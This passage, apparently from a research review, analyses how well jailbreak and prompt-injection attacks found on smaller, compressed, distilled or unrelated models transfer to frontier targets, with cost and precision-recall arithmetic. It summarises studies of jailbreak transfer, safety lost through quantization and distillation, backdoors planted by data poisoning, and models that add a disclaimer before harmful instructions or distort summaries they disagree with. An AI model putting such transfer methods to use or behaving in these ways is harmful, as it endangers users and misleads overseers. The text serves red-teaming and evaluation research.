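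The *APort Vault* counts imply that an attack that had beaten one model had about a 9% chance of beating another, averaged over all pairs of models. A random attack beat a random model only 0.36% of the time, so a tester who tried only the attacks that had beaten one model would find failures on another at about 25 times the rate of random picking. But the tester would miss about 91% of the second model's failures, and by the cost rule for proxies, the stand-in would have to cost less than about 8% as much as the target to be worth using.

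### Using a weaker model as a screen

The transfer rate from the target to the proxy is the proxy's recall, the share of the target's failures that the proxy would have flagged. The rate from the proxy to the target is the proxy's precision, the share of the cases it flags that also fail on the target. Because transfer is asymmetric, a weak model can catch most of a strong model's failures while also flagging many cases that the strong model handles correctly.

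The results from Korgul and colleagues show how five proxies would have performed if GPT-5 had been the target. The last column gives recall minus flag rate, and a proxy's relative cost must be below this value.

| Stand-in for GPT-5 | Cases flagged | Confirmed on GPT-5 | Precision | Recall | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 3.7** | 128 | 72 | 56% | 90% | 70% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 104 | 59 | 57% | 74% | 57% |
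| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 171 | 65 | 38% | 81% | 54% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 192 | 63 | 33% | 79% | 48% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 273 | 71 | 26% | 89% | 45% |

Llama 4 Maverick makes a better screen than DeepSeek-R1, even though it was the least capable agent in the study and completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 67% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 is the worse screen because it so often fails on cases that GPT-5 passes. If running each stand-in cost a tenth as much as running GPT-5, finding one confirmed failure would cost as much as 2.8 GPT-5 runs with Llama 4 Maverick, 4.7 with DeepSeek-R1, and 7.9 when testing GPT-5 directly.

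These results slightly overstate how useful the stand-ins are. Of GPT-5's 80 failures, 77 involved an injected button rather than a link. The benchmark alternated between buttons and links, so about half the cases probably had buttons. A tester could have flagged every button case without running a model and achieved a recall of 96% and a precision of about 24%, which is about as good as DeepSeek-R1. Among button cases, DeepSeek-R1 still helps somewhat. It failed on 191 of them, and GPT-5 also failed on at least 68 of those (36%). Before using a stand-in, a tester should check whether a simple rule predicts failures as well.

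How the cases were produced also matters. Korgul and colleagues ran a fixed list of cases on every model, while people in the competition kept changing an attack until it beat the model they were targeting. An easy attack was enough against an easily broken model like Qwen3 VL 235B, so nobody had a reason to keep looking for a harder one. An automated search on such a model that stops at its first success will likewise mostly collect attacks that only work on weak models.

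This would explain how Qwen3 VL 235B could fail on at least 44% of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, even though none of the attacks found on Qwen beat Opus. A weak model seems more useful for filtering candidate attacks from elsewhere than for generating them. A tester who has to generate attacks on a stand-in should probably use the most attack-resistant model they can afford, which isn't always the largest or most capable. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its vulnerability. Model family and training seemed to matter more.

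### Attacks that did reach frontier models

In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against pessimism about frontier models. They searched for jailbreaks on gpt-oss:120B, an open model from OpenAI, allowing up to 100 attempts for each of 50 harmful requests. The attacks were conversations in ordinary language. A judge model scored each response from 0 (a full refusal) to 5 (a detailed guide that a novice could follow). The team then replayed, unchanged, 40 attacks that had scored 5.

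| Target | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 90% | 27.5% |
| **GPT-5** | 70% | 17.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 70% | 22.5% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 15% | 5% |

The 70% transfer rate to GPT-5 may be so much higher than the less than 2% that Hofer and colleagues found partly because the source model, gpt-oss:120B, was itself hard to break. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed attacks from three other open models on it, only 24% of those from gpt-oss:20B worked, 6% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% of those from Qwen3-8B. So this study shows the same asymmetry, with a source model that was among the more resistant. Size alone doesn't predict the pattern, since attacks from Qwen3-8B worked 64% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 16% on the much smaller gpt-oss:20B.

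The kind of text probably matters too. An optimized suffix is mostly nonsense to a human reader and may depend on quirks of the model used to produce it, whereas any capable model can follow a conversation. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes a method that tries many kinds of jailbreak on a proxy, learns which kinds work best and uses those on the target. With Gemma-3-4B as the proxy, it succeeded about 82% of the time on Gemma-3-27B. The method doesn't replay fixed texts, so this rate isn't comparable with the others, but it suggests that testers can use a small model to learn which kinds of attack to try, even when the exact wording doesn't transfer. Attacks in ordinary language can still fail to transfer. People wrote the competition attacks, and none of those from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

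The definition of success accounts for some of the gap. Requiring a score of 5 instead of 4 cuts the success rate on GPT-5 from 70% to 17.5%. The lower threshold is defensible, because a response that scores 4 is still a nearly complete set of harmful instructions. In the agent tests, though, an attack succeeded only if the agent sent the money.

Another difference is that gpt-oss:120B served as both the model under attack and the judge. The search kept whatever this judge scored highly, including any harmless responses it tended to overrate, and the same judge then scored the replays. Judge error can be large in this kind of work. In experiments by Hofer and colleagues, only 29% of the attacks on GPT-5 that a judge model marked as successful had actually succeeded.

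The two studies also selected their attacks differently. The 40 conversations were the top-scoring results from a search of up to 100 attempts per request, while Hofer and colleagues kept any string that had worked at least once in six runs. Neither study varied the text, threshold, judge and selection one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The gap between Claude and the other models is easier to interpret because all five models faced the same 40 attacks and the same judge. A tester who assumed that attacks transfer to Claude Opus 4.7 at the rate measured on GPT-5 would have expected four times as many confirmed failures as the replay found.

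### Checking what happens without the attack

An attack can appear to transfer even when it has no effect, because the target model may answer some harmful requests anyway. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, used Qwen2-VL-7B to make an image that encourages a model to comply with harmful requests. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26% of requests with the image added and 24% without the attack. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% without the attack to 20% with it.

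The test probably used 50 requests, since the percentages are round. If so, GPT-5 gave one more harmful answer with the image than without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave five fewer. A test that small can't rule out a modest effect in either direction, but it gives no good reason to think the attack transferred to either model.

The same image clearly worked on some open models. On one set of requests, it raised the harmful-answer rate of Qwen-VL-Chat, an older model in the same family, from 1.9% to 71.9%. On another set, LLaVA's rate rose only from 80% without the image to 88% with it, which is weaker evidence of transfer.

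An older attack in the same comparison shows that a transfer rate can mislead when it is reported without a baseline. The attack succeeded on 98% of requests on its source model. Across five other models, the average was 20% with the attack and 41% without it, so the attack made them about half as likely to comply. A paper that reported only the 20% could have called this partial transfer.

This makes some other results hard to interpret. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks optimized on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure can't count as evidence of transfer without knowing how often the model answered the same requests before the attack changed them. In the image study, the same model answered 30% of requests with no attack, but the two studies used different requests, so their rates can't be compared directly.

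An attack often changes several things at once, and each may need its own baseline. Cui and colleagues reworded the requests and added an image. LLaVA's rate was 92% with the new wording alone, higher than with the new wording and the image together. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found that gpt-oss:120B gave no seriously harmful answers to the plain requests. When they sent it only the last message of each attack, without the earlier conversation, 48% of the responses scored 4 or 5. The paper's closed-model results don't include that comparison, so rewording the request may account for part of the 70% on GPT-5.

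The natural baseline for prompt injection is the attacker's instruction in plain words. Hofer and colleagues found that on Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction worked about 25% of the time in the messaging tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, but almost never in the other two settings. An optimized attack that succeeds 25% of the time would therefore improve on the baseline in the email tasks, one of those two settings, but not in the messaging tasks.

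A tester can add the baseline at the confirmation stage by running the target on each flagged request with and without the attack. If the target fails both ways, the failure should still be fixed, but it shouldn't count as a success of the proxy search, because the tester could have found it by sending the plain request to the target.

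## Choosing or training a smaller model to stand in for the target

Hofer and colleagues found attack strings on Qwen3-4B that worked about a quarter of the time on larger Qwen models and almost never on GPT-5. The choice of stand-in can therefore determine whether a search finds anything. Testers can use an existing smaller model, compress the target, or train another model to imitate it. Outside auditors usually have fewer of these options than the developer.

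| Stand-in | Who can use it | What is likely to differ from the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller sibling from the same family** | The developer, and anyone else if it is public | Less skill, and possibly different safety training |
| **Distilled model** | The developer, or an outsider who can collect enough of the target's answers | Anything the collected answers didn't cover, often including refusals |
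| **Compressed copy** | The developer, or anyone if the target's weights are public | Answers that were close to the line between complying and refusing |
| **Earlier checkpoint** | Usually only the developer | Everything that later training changed |
| **Unrelated open model** | Anyone | Training data, safety training and often size |

An earlier checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. It is as large as the finished model and takes about as much compute to run, but it lets the developer start looking for failures before training ends. If the developer has already tested the checkpoint, reusing those results takes no extra compute, and the cases that failed are a natural place to start testing the finished model.

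### Compressed copies

One way to make a stand-in is to compress the target itself. *Quantization* stores each of the model's weights less precisely, and *pruning* removes some of them. Both leave most of the model's knowledge in place but can change which requests it refuses, so a compressed copy may not be the safest choice even though it is made from the target.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with quantized copies of themselves. The mildest quantization, to 8 bits, barely changed the probabilities the models gave to ordinary text. In one test, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests and supplied the start of a compliant reply. The 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers about as often as the original, but the verdict on whether the answer was harmful changed for 9.6% of requests, in both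 directions. These figures imply that the copy failed on only about three-quarters of the requests the original failed on. Rerunning the original produced identical text, so the copy's tiny rounding errors were enough to cause these changes.

A smaller or unrelated model is unlikely to match the target better than that on such borderline cases, at least with one run per case. The match may be closer in ordinary use, where the start of the reply isn't supplied, because supplying it leaves many answers borderline. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites earlier work on social bias in which quantization was 3 to 11 times as likely to change a model's uncertain answers as its confident ones.

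At 4 bits, each weight takes one of only sixteen values, and the failure rate itself can change. The number of verdicts that changed in each direction shows how well two of Kaya's 4-bit copies would have screened for their originals:

| Model and test | Original failed | Copy failed | Both failed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-3B, 400 jailbreak prompts** | 180 | 139 | 126 | 91% | 70% |
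| **Qwen2.5-3B, 562 requests with a supplied start** | 101 | 136 | 68 | 50% | 67% |

Compression removed more failures than it added in the Llama model, but added more than it removed in the Qwen model. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test. The compressed Llama model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The table relies on labels from an automated judge, which put the increase in harmful Qwen answers at 6 percentage points. When Kaya labeled a sample of the Qwen replies by hand, the increase was about 19 points, with a wide margin of error.

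Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size as the rounding errors would have had the same effect. Random errors of that size shifted the models in both directions, and the shifts averaged out to almost nothing. Scaling the real rounding error up or down changed the models' behavior roughly in proportion. The shift therefore depends on the exact errors in one particular copy. A different 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model significantly.

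*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports larger losses. It tested 51 combinations of model and storage format, using models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A copy whose refusal rate falls by 68 points must flag at least 68% of cases. Since recall can't exceed 100%, its recall minus its flag rate is at most 32 points, so it could save money only if it cost less than 32% as much as the original.

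One of the nine was a copy of Llama-3.2-3B made with a common method called AWQ, and it refused 23 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no significant change on jailbreak prompts. The two studies used different prompts and software, so their results don't contradict each other, but a tester can't tell from the compression method alone whether a copy is faithful.

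Pruning is no more predictable. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) removed half the weights of two models by two methods. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 101% of its original safety score, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept only 77% to 78%. The score averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones, so opposite changes could cancel out in the Llama result. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, *UniComp* found essentially no correlation between the shares of general performance and safety score that a copy kept. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp change in refusal between 30% and 50% pruning, while 4-bit quantization preserved refusals better.

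Even a faithful copy may be too slow or use too much memory. In speed tests by von Rad and colleagues, 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B took 69% to 76% as long as the original to respond and used about half the memory. Pruning half the weights saved almost no time unless the removed weights followed a regular pattern that the hardware could exploit, and even then the pruned model took about 62% as long as the original.

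By the cost rule, a copy that costs 69% as much as its original needs a gap of at least 69 points between recall and flag rate. In Kaya's tests, the gap was 35 points for the Llama copy and 43 for the Qwen copy. Failures were common in those tests, which narrows the gap. If failures were rare and the Llama copy kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, its gap would approach 64 points, which is still slightly too small. A quantized copy makes more sense when the tester doesn't have enough memory to run the original. The quantized copy may also be the target itself, since people who run models on phones and laptops usually run quantized copies.

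### Model similarity and shared jailbreaks

Smaller models from the target's family and unrelated models can take far less compute to run than a compressed copy, but they have less in common with the target. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether the similarity between two models predicts whether they share jailbreaks. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, which gives 380 pairs counting each direction separately.

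Every model received the same 10,329 inputs, made by applying 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered each input ten times, for about 2 million answers in all. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). The *strength* of a jailbreak on the source model was its average score over the ten answers. A jailbreak counted as a success on the target model if at least one of the target's ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

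Repeating the runs mattered because, for nearly one input in five, the ten answers included both the lowest and the highest possible score, and a single run could have produced either score.

Angell and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by giving each one 10,000 harmless prompts and recording its internal activations about 80% of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts whose activations were closest. The similarity is the number of neighbor pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If the lists share 50 of 100 neighbors on average, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. They chose harmless prompts so that the measure would not depend on how the models refuse.

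Angell and colleagues compared the pairs using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen input that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that strength on the source perfectly separates the target's failures from its passes. A raw transfer rate would have been a poor way to compare so many pairs, because it depends on how easy the target is to break and on the cutoff for a success on the source.

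AUROC is closely related to the cost rule. For a stand-in that gives only pass or fail verdicts,

AUROC = (1 + r − a) / 2

where r is recall and a is the false-alarm rate. A stand-in with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has an AUROC of 0.9. Its precision would still be only 8% if the target failed on 1% of cases, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that most flagged cases will be confirmed.

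No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so low similarity isn't a good reason to reject a stand-in before running a pilot. Similarity and AUROC looked more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models were that large. Those six form 15 pairs, three of which are between versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

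The study also leaves out the direction of transfer. Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions because their similarity measure is the same either way. But attacks transfer better from strong models to weak ones, and a tester with a small stand-in usually needs to transfer them from weak to strong. All 20 models were open and text-only, and none was a frontier target. The similarity measure also requires the internal activations of both models, so an outside auditor couldn't calculate it for a closed model.

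Outsiders can sometimes compare output probabilities instead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) does this for eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a Gemini model, on 3,270 yes-or-no questions. It measures how closely each pair of models matched in their confidence in "yes", and whether deleting a sentence from a question changed both models' confidence in the same way. Between open and closed models, the median r² (the share of variation in one model's scores explained by the other's) was 0.67 for confidence and 0.40 for the effect of deletions. Models can therefore agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the question. If failures work the same way, a small change to an input that makes both models fail could stop the failure in only one of them.

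Belonging to the same family did not reliably predict how closely two models' confidence matched. Llama 3.3-70B matched GPT-4o more closely (0.85) than Qwen-7B matched Qwen-14B (0.80), and the smallest Qwen, with 0.5 billion parameters, matched every model poorly, including the larger Qwen models. The study tested reading questions rather than safety failures, and it left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because users can't see their output probabilities.

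Smaller models from the target's family may be better at showing what kinds of failure to look for than at predicting individual failures. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) sorted by type the mistakes that Qwen and Llama models made on math problems. Small and large models of the same family made each type in similar proportions, and the proportions for three small models combined were closer to the large model's than those for any one of them. But two models can make the same kinds of mistake equally often on different problems. GPT-4o-mini also labeled the mistakes for every model, and bias in its labels may have made the proportions look more alike than they were.

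### Training a stand-in on the target's answers

If similar models share jailbreaks, making a stand-in more similar to the target might improve it. Angell and colleagues tested this with three pairs of models from different families. They trained each stand-in on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, mixed with the stand-in's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep its safeguards. The training data included none of the target's answers to harmful requests.

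Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest gain, from 0.28 to 0.42, came from training Qwen-2.5 14B on answers from Gemma-2 27B. The two models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful on the target, whether they came from the fixed set or from a new search on the student. Distilling within a family barely changed similarity, perhaps because models in a family often already share training data or come from the same larger model.

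Similarity may not be the only reason transfer improved. The extra refusals could have made the students harder to break, and attacks that beat a more resistant model tend to work better on other models. Training the same students on the same refusals but with their own harmless answers would help separate the two explanations. The measured gain is also in something like precision, and it gives little information about recall.

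A distilled model can closely resemble its teacher and still fail differently. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) tested whether a judge model could identify which of two answers came from the teacher. For a Qwen pair, distillation roughly halved the judge's advantage over guessing, from 0.158 to 0.081. But such comparisons consist mostly of ordinary answers, and a tester looking for rare failures needs the unusual ones to match.

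Gaps in the student's training data can lead a search to report failures the target doesn't have or miss ones it does. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes students that learned a medical model's knowledge without its safety behavior and gave unsafe answers where the teacher refused. A search on those students would find spurious failures. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors, which are harmful behaviors hidden behind a trigger, did not carry over effectively to distilled students. If the trigger never appears in the training prompts, the student has no example of the behavior to copy, and a search on the student would miss it.

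Training also adds a fixed cost that the cost rule leaves out. If training costs T and the tester screens N cases, each proxy run effectively costs c + T/N. Angell and colleagues kept T low by starting from finished models, and all their experiments took less than two weeks on one server. Von Rad and colleagues tested distilled models that had been cut from a larger model and then retrained, which took an estimated 120 to 140 hours on a large cluster. A stand-in that expensive has to screen many cases, or serve several testers, before it saves more than it cost to train.

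### Repeated replies and several stand-ins

The smallest stand-ins are hundreds of times smaller than the target. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) asked whether attacks made on large models also work on models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. They wanted a filter that lets a tiny model answer each prompt first and blocks the prompt if the draft answers look unsafe. For a tester, this large-to-small transfer determines recall, the share of the target's failures that a search on the small model can find.

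Cai and colleagues made 30,000 jailbreak prompts using three larger models, two of them with about 70 billion parameters, and collected more than 4 million replies from six small models. With one reply per prompt, the transfer rate reached 88% for prompts from GCG, an automated method. For another method, AutoDAN, it peaked at 53% and was mostly below 20%. These rates are hard to interpret as recall because the paper describes them as the share of successful attacks that transferred, but its formula also counts prompts that failed on the large model. Including those prompts would lower the rate even if every successful attack transferred.

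Taking up to 35 replies from a small model hardly changed the transfer rate. The formula nearly guarantees this because it averages over the replies, and an average doesn't rise just because it includes more of them. More replies do matter under a rule that flags a prompt if any reply is unsafe. If a small model gives an unsafe answer 10% of the time and its replies are independent, this rule catches the prompt 10% of the time with one reply and 88% of the time with 20. With 20 replies, it would also flag 18% of harmless prompts that produce an unsafe reply 1% of the time. Cai and colleagues saw both effects. For their main tests, they flagged a prompt only if more than 15% of 20 replies were unsafe, which let 98% of harmless prompts through.

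A model that works well as a filter may still work poorly as a screen. A filter has to separate attacks from harmless questions, but a tester's cases may all be attacks, and a screen has to pick out the few that succeed against the target. A tiny model with little safety training could fail on nearly all the attacks. Its recall would be excellent, but its flag rate would be almost as high, making it useless under the cost rule. The benign prompts in this study can't show whether that happens, so a pilot for such a model needs many harmful prompts that the target refuses.

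Cai and colleagues used one small model at a time, so their results don't show the benefit of combining different ones. Suppose two stand-ins each cost 1% as much as the target, flag 5% of cases and catch half the failures, as in the earlier example with 200 failures in 10,000 cases. If they miss failures independently, running the target on every case that either one flags would find 150 failures instead of 100. The cost per failure would rise from 600 to at most about 770, because the tester would also have to check both models' false alarms. If the two stand-ins miss the same failures, the second adds cost without finding anything new. Testers therefore have a reason to choose stand-ins with different training, even if each is slightly worse alone.

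### The proposal for public "analog" models

Outside auditors of a closed model can use a smaller model from the same family only if the developer has released one. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to also release a small "analog" of it. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the large model and a closely matching design. It would be trained on the same data with the same objectives, and further trained by distillation from the large model. The laboratory would publish the analog's weights under a permissive license within one to three months of deploying the large model.

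The strongest arguments for an analog are access and price. Without one, most auditors must use an unrelated model, which Hofer and colleagues showed can work badly. Their tests also give some reason to think a small analog could work. Attack strings from Qwen3-4B had some success on Qwen3-235B, though the smaller model has only 1.7% as many parameters, which is within the proposed range. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the price of training a frontier model. For one auditor screening 100,000 cases, that would add 93 cents to each. If the laboratory pays for the analog and publishes it, other auditors can use it without paying to train their own.

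Most of the technical evidence in the proposal is about a different subject, *steering vectors*, which are sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. In one experiment, researchers found a vector that suppressed a backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and translated it for two larger models, where the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. In another, vectors translated from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion had nearly the same effect as vectors made directly for the larger model.

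These results show that a remedy can carry over between models, but they don't show that a failure found in the small model will occur in the large one, or that the small model will reveal the large one's failures. The backdoor experiment didn't test either prediction, because the larger models already had the backdoor. The finding that backdoors often don't survive distillation suggests that an analog might lack the behavior an auditor is looking for. Translating a vector also requires access to the large model's activations, which the public would not have.

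The size gap is also a problem, because the larger models in these experiments had at most eight times as many parameters as the smaller ones, while an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its target. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviors may appear only at frontier scale and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

The proposal would also require laboratories to check before release that an analog doesn't help people develop jailbreaks. This conflicts with using the analog to search for failures, because a good stand-in shares the target's weaknesses and would therefore be as useful to attackers as to auditors. Giving the analog only to vetted auditors would reduce this risk, but it would remove the broad access that is the proposal's main attraction.

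Laboratories could settle much of the uncertainty about fidelity by running the same test cases on the analog and the full model and publishing the four counts for each kind of failure. Auditors could then calculate precision and recall without access to the full model's weights, and decide whether the analog is worth using for the failures they care about.

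## Failures that appear or disappear as models grow

A small stand-in can reveal only failures that occur in models of its size. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their proposed analogs. The attack studies provide little evidence about it, because an attacker keeps changing the text until a model fails. A tester also needs to know whether a small model misbehaves on the same ordinary requests as a large one.

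The answer depends on the failure. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, tested 24 models on newly generated prompts that they did not tailor to any one model. The models included four sizes of Gemma 3, an open family from Google, with 1 to 27 billion parameters (1B to 27B):

| Share of prompts on which the model failed | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answered a harmful request unsafely** | 6.2% | 8.6% | 15.6% | 14.5% |
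| **Gave a wrong answer to a factual question** | 53.6% | 25.8% | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| **Refused a harmless question** | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| **Disclosed personal data from a document** | 70.2% | 76.1% | 62.5% | 74.6% |

Unsafe answers more than doubled between the smallest model and the largest, while wrong answers fell by almost three-quarters. Disclosure of personal data went up and down without a clear trend.

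These totals limit how well the 1B model could screen for the 27B model's failures, whichever prompts each one failed on. The 1B model would flag 6.2% of the harmful requests, and the 27B model fails on 14.5%. Even if the 27B model failed on every flagged request, recall would be 6.2/14.5, or 43%. In the notation of the cost rule, recall can't exceed f/p, the flag rate divided by the target's failure rate.

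For factual questions, the limit is on precision. The 1B model would flag 53.6% of the questions, but the 27B model fails on only 14.4%, so at least 73% of the flagged questions would not be failures for the 27B model. A tester can calculate both limits from published failure rates before running the two models on the same questions. The real figures will be worse unless one model's failures all lie within the other's.

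### Failures that need capability

To explain the rise in unsafe answers, Deniz and colleagues read replies to a separate set of harmful requests. The larger Gemma model often opened with an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full. In one example, the 27B model warned against manipulating a colleague and then gave step-by-step instructions for doing it, while the 1B model refused. In another, the 1B model answered, but its advice was too general to count as harmful. Some small models may therefore pass a safety test because they aren't capable of giving useful answers to harmful requests.

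The paper doesn't report how often either pattern occurred, so the examples can't explain the whole trend. A general tendency to refuse probably doesn't fully explain why the 1B model gave fewer unsafe answers than the 27B model. Its unsafe answer rate was 8.3 percentage points lower, but it refused only 3.4 points more of the harmless questions. The 4B model refused almost no harmless questions and still gave fewer unsafe answers than the two larger models.

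The size of the trend is less certain than its direction. Deniz and colleagues favored prompts on which models disagree, which may have widened the differences. On older, fixed safety tests, the gap between the 1B and 27B models was only 1.1 points. The trend also varied by subject. Unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 19.6% for requests involving deception, but only from 11.9% to 17.8% for those involving computer attacks. The 1B model's recall can therefore be at most 31% for deception and 67% for computer attacks.

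Other families didn't follow the Gemma pattern. Five Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 122 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to between 0.9% and 1.4% of the requests, and the rate didn't consistently rise or fall with size. In the Llama 3 family, the 8B model was safer than the 70B model, but the 1B and 3B models did not continue the trend.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a steeper rise in a task with no harmful request. They asked models to summarize short reports. Each report had two versions that differed only in the main claim, such as whether infants should sleep on their backs or their stomachs. A summary counted as faithful if it kept that claim unchanged, even if the model added a separate disclaimer. The *gap* is the faithfulness rate for claims the model agrees with minus the rate for claims it disagrees with.

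The 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models both summarized reports they agreed with more faithfully than other reports. On safety topics (health and scientific misinformation and social bias), this gap grew from 12.7 points at 8B to 44.3 points at 70B. On facts and mathematics, it grew from 12.5 to 29.9 points. Each gap is close to the failure rate on the other reports, because both models faithfully summarized nearly all the reports they agreed with. A search on the 8B model could therefore have found at most about 30% of the 70B model's failures on safety topics.

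Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models hold firmer beliefs, notice conflicts more reliably and have learned more strongly to suppress claims that conflict with those beliefs. Their results for Tulu 3, an open family whose developers released copies from several stages of training, suggest that size matters mainly in combination with training:

| Overall gap, in points | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
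| **After training on example answers** | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| **After further training on comparisons of better and worse answers** | 26.1 | 31.2 |

After the first training stage, the failure was rare in both sizes and slightly rarer in the larger model. After the second stage, the 70B model stated the opposite of the source, with no warning, in its summaries of 46.9% of the safety reports it disagreed with, up from 6.2%. In the OLMo 3 family, the larger model already had the wider gap after the first stage, at 12.3 points compared with 5.0. A small stand-in should therefore have gone through the same later training as the target, which a shared family name doesn't guarantee.

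### Failures caused by a lack of capability

Wrong answers to factual questions are the simplest example of failures that disappear as models grow, because a larger model usually knows more. When a small model misbehaves, it's harder to tell whether it can't follow the situation or learned the behavior in training.

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tried to separate these causes with 351 dilemmas. In the first version of each dilemma, one action is the safe choice. The second version adds an update that makes the same action harmful. For instance, leaving a computer process alone may be sensible until monitoring shows that it is encrypting the company's files. The paper's *brittleness rate* is the share of initially correct dilemmas in which the model sticks to the same action after the update.

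Llama-3.1-8B had a brittleness rate of 77.6%, while the other 11 models tested ranged from 16.2% to 43.8%. An automated judge then read 121 written answers in which 11 of the 12 models had failed. Ten of these models acknowledged the update in every answer but stuck to the harmful action anyway. Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged it in 59% of its answers. Choi and Kwon conclude that Llama-3.1-8B failed because of its limited ability, whereas the others understood the update and overrode it.

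Poor comprehension may explain some of Llama-3.1-8B's failures on the safety dilemmas, but its training probably explains many of the others. The published counts imply that 27 of the answers came from this model, and that in 16 of them it acknowledged the update but still failed. Some of its other answers were refusals with no explanation, and we can't tell from those whether it understood. On commonsense questions with similar updates, its brittleness rate was 21.8%, almost identical to the 22.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. If the smaller model were generally unable to follow updates, it would have failed more often on those questions too.

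Models with the same failure rate can also fail for different reasons. On dilemmas about scarce resources, the brittleness rate was 51.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 51.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude dismissed the update as false or manipulative in 62% of its failed answers on these dilemmas, while Llama tended to hedge instead of committing to an action. Training a model to trust reliable updates might therefore help Claude considerably but do nothing for Llama. A developer who tests a fix on a small model needs to know that the small model fails for the same reasons as the target, and a matching failure rate is weak evidence of that.

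### Failures that stay about the same

The clearest example of something that stays constant across model sizes comes from *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a model's training data. An attacker can use poisoning to create a backdoor that responds to a trigger phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data that taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but they saw no successful attack with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the attack.

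Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, a developer who saw an attack with 250 documents succeed on the smallest model would have expected an attack on the largest to need about 5,400. Developers can therefore use small models to make good predictions about larger ones if they know which quantity stays constant.

Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of documents in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, poisoned fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) made models comply with harmful requests. The models they trained from scratch had at most 13 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for frontier models. The tests also measured how easily a backdoor forms, not whether searching a small model would reveal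 one in the target.

Emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of example misbehaves on unrelated questions, depends more on model size. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that the misbehavior is broad but uneven, so a model may fail on some questions and not others.

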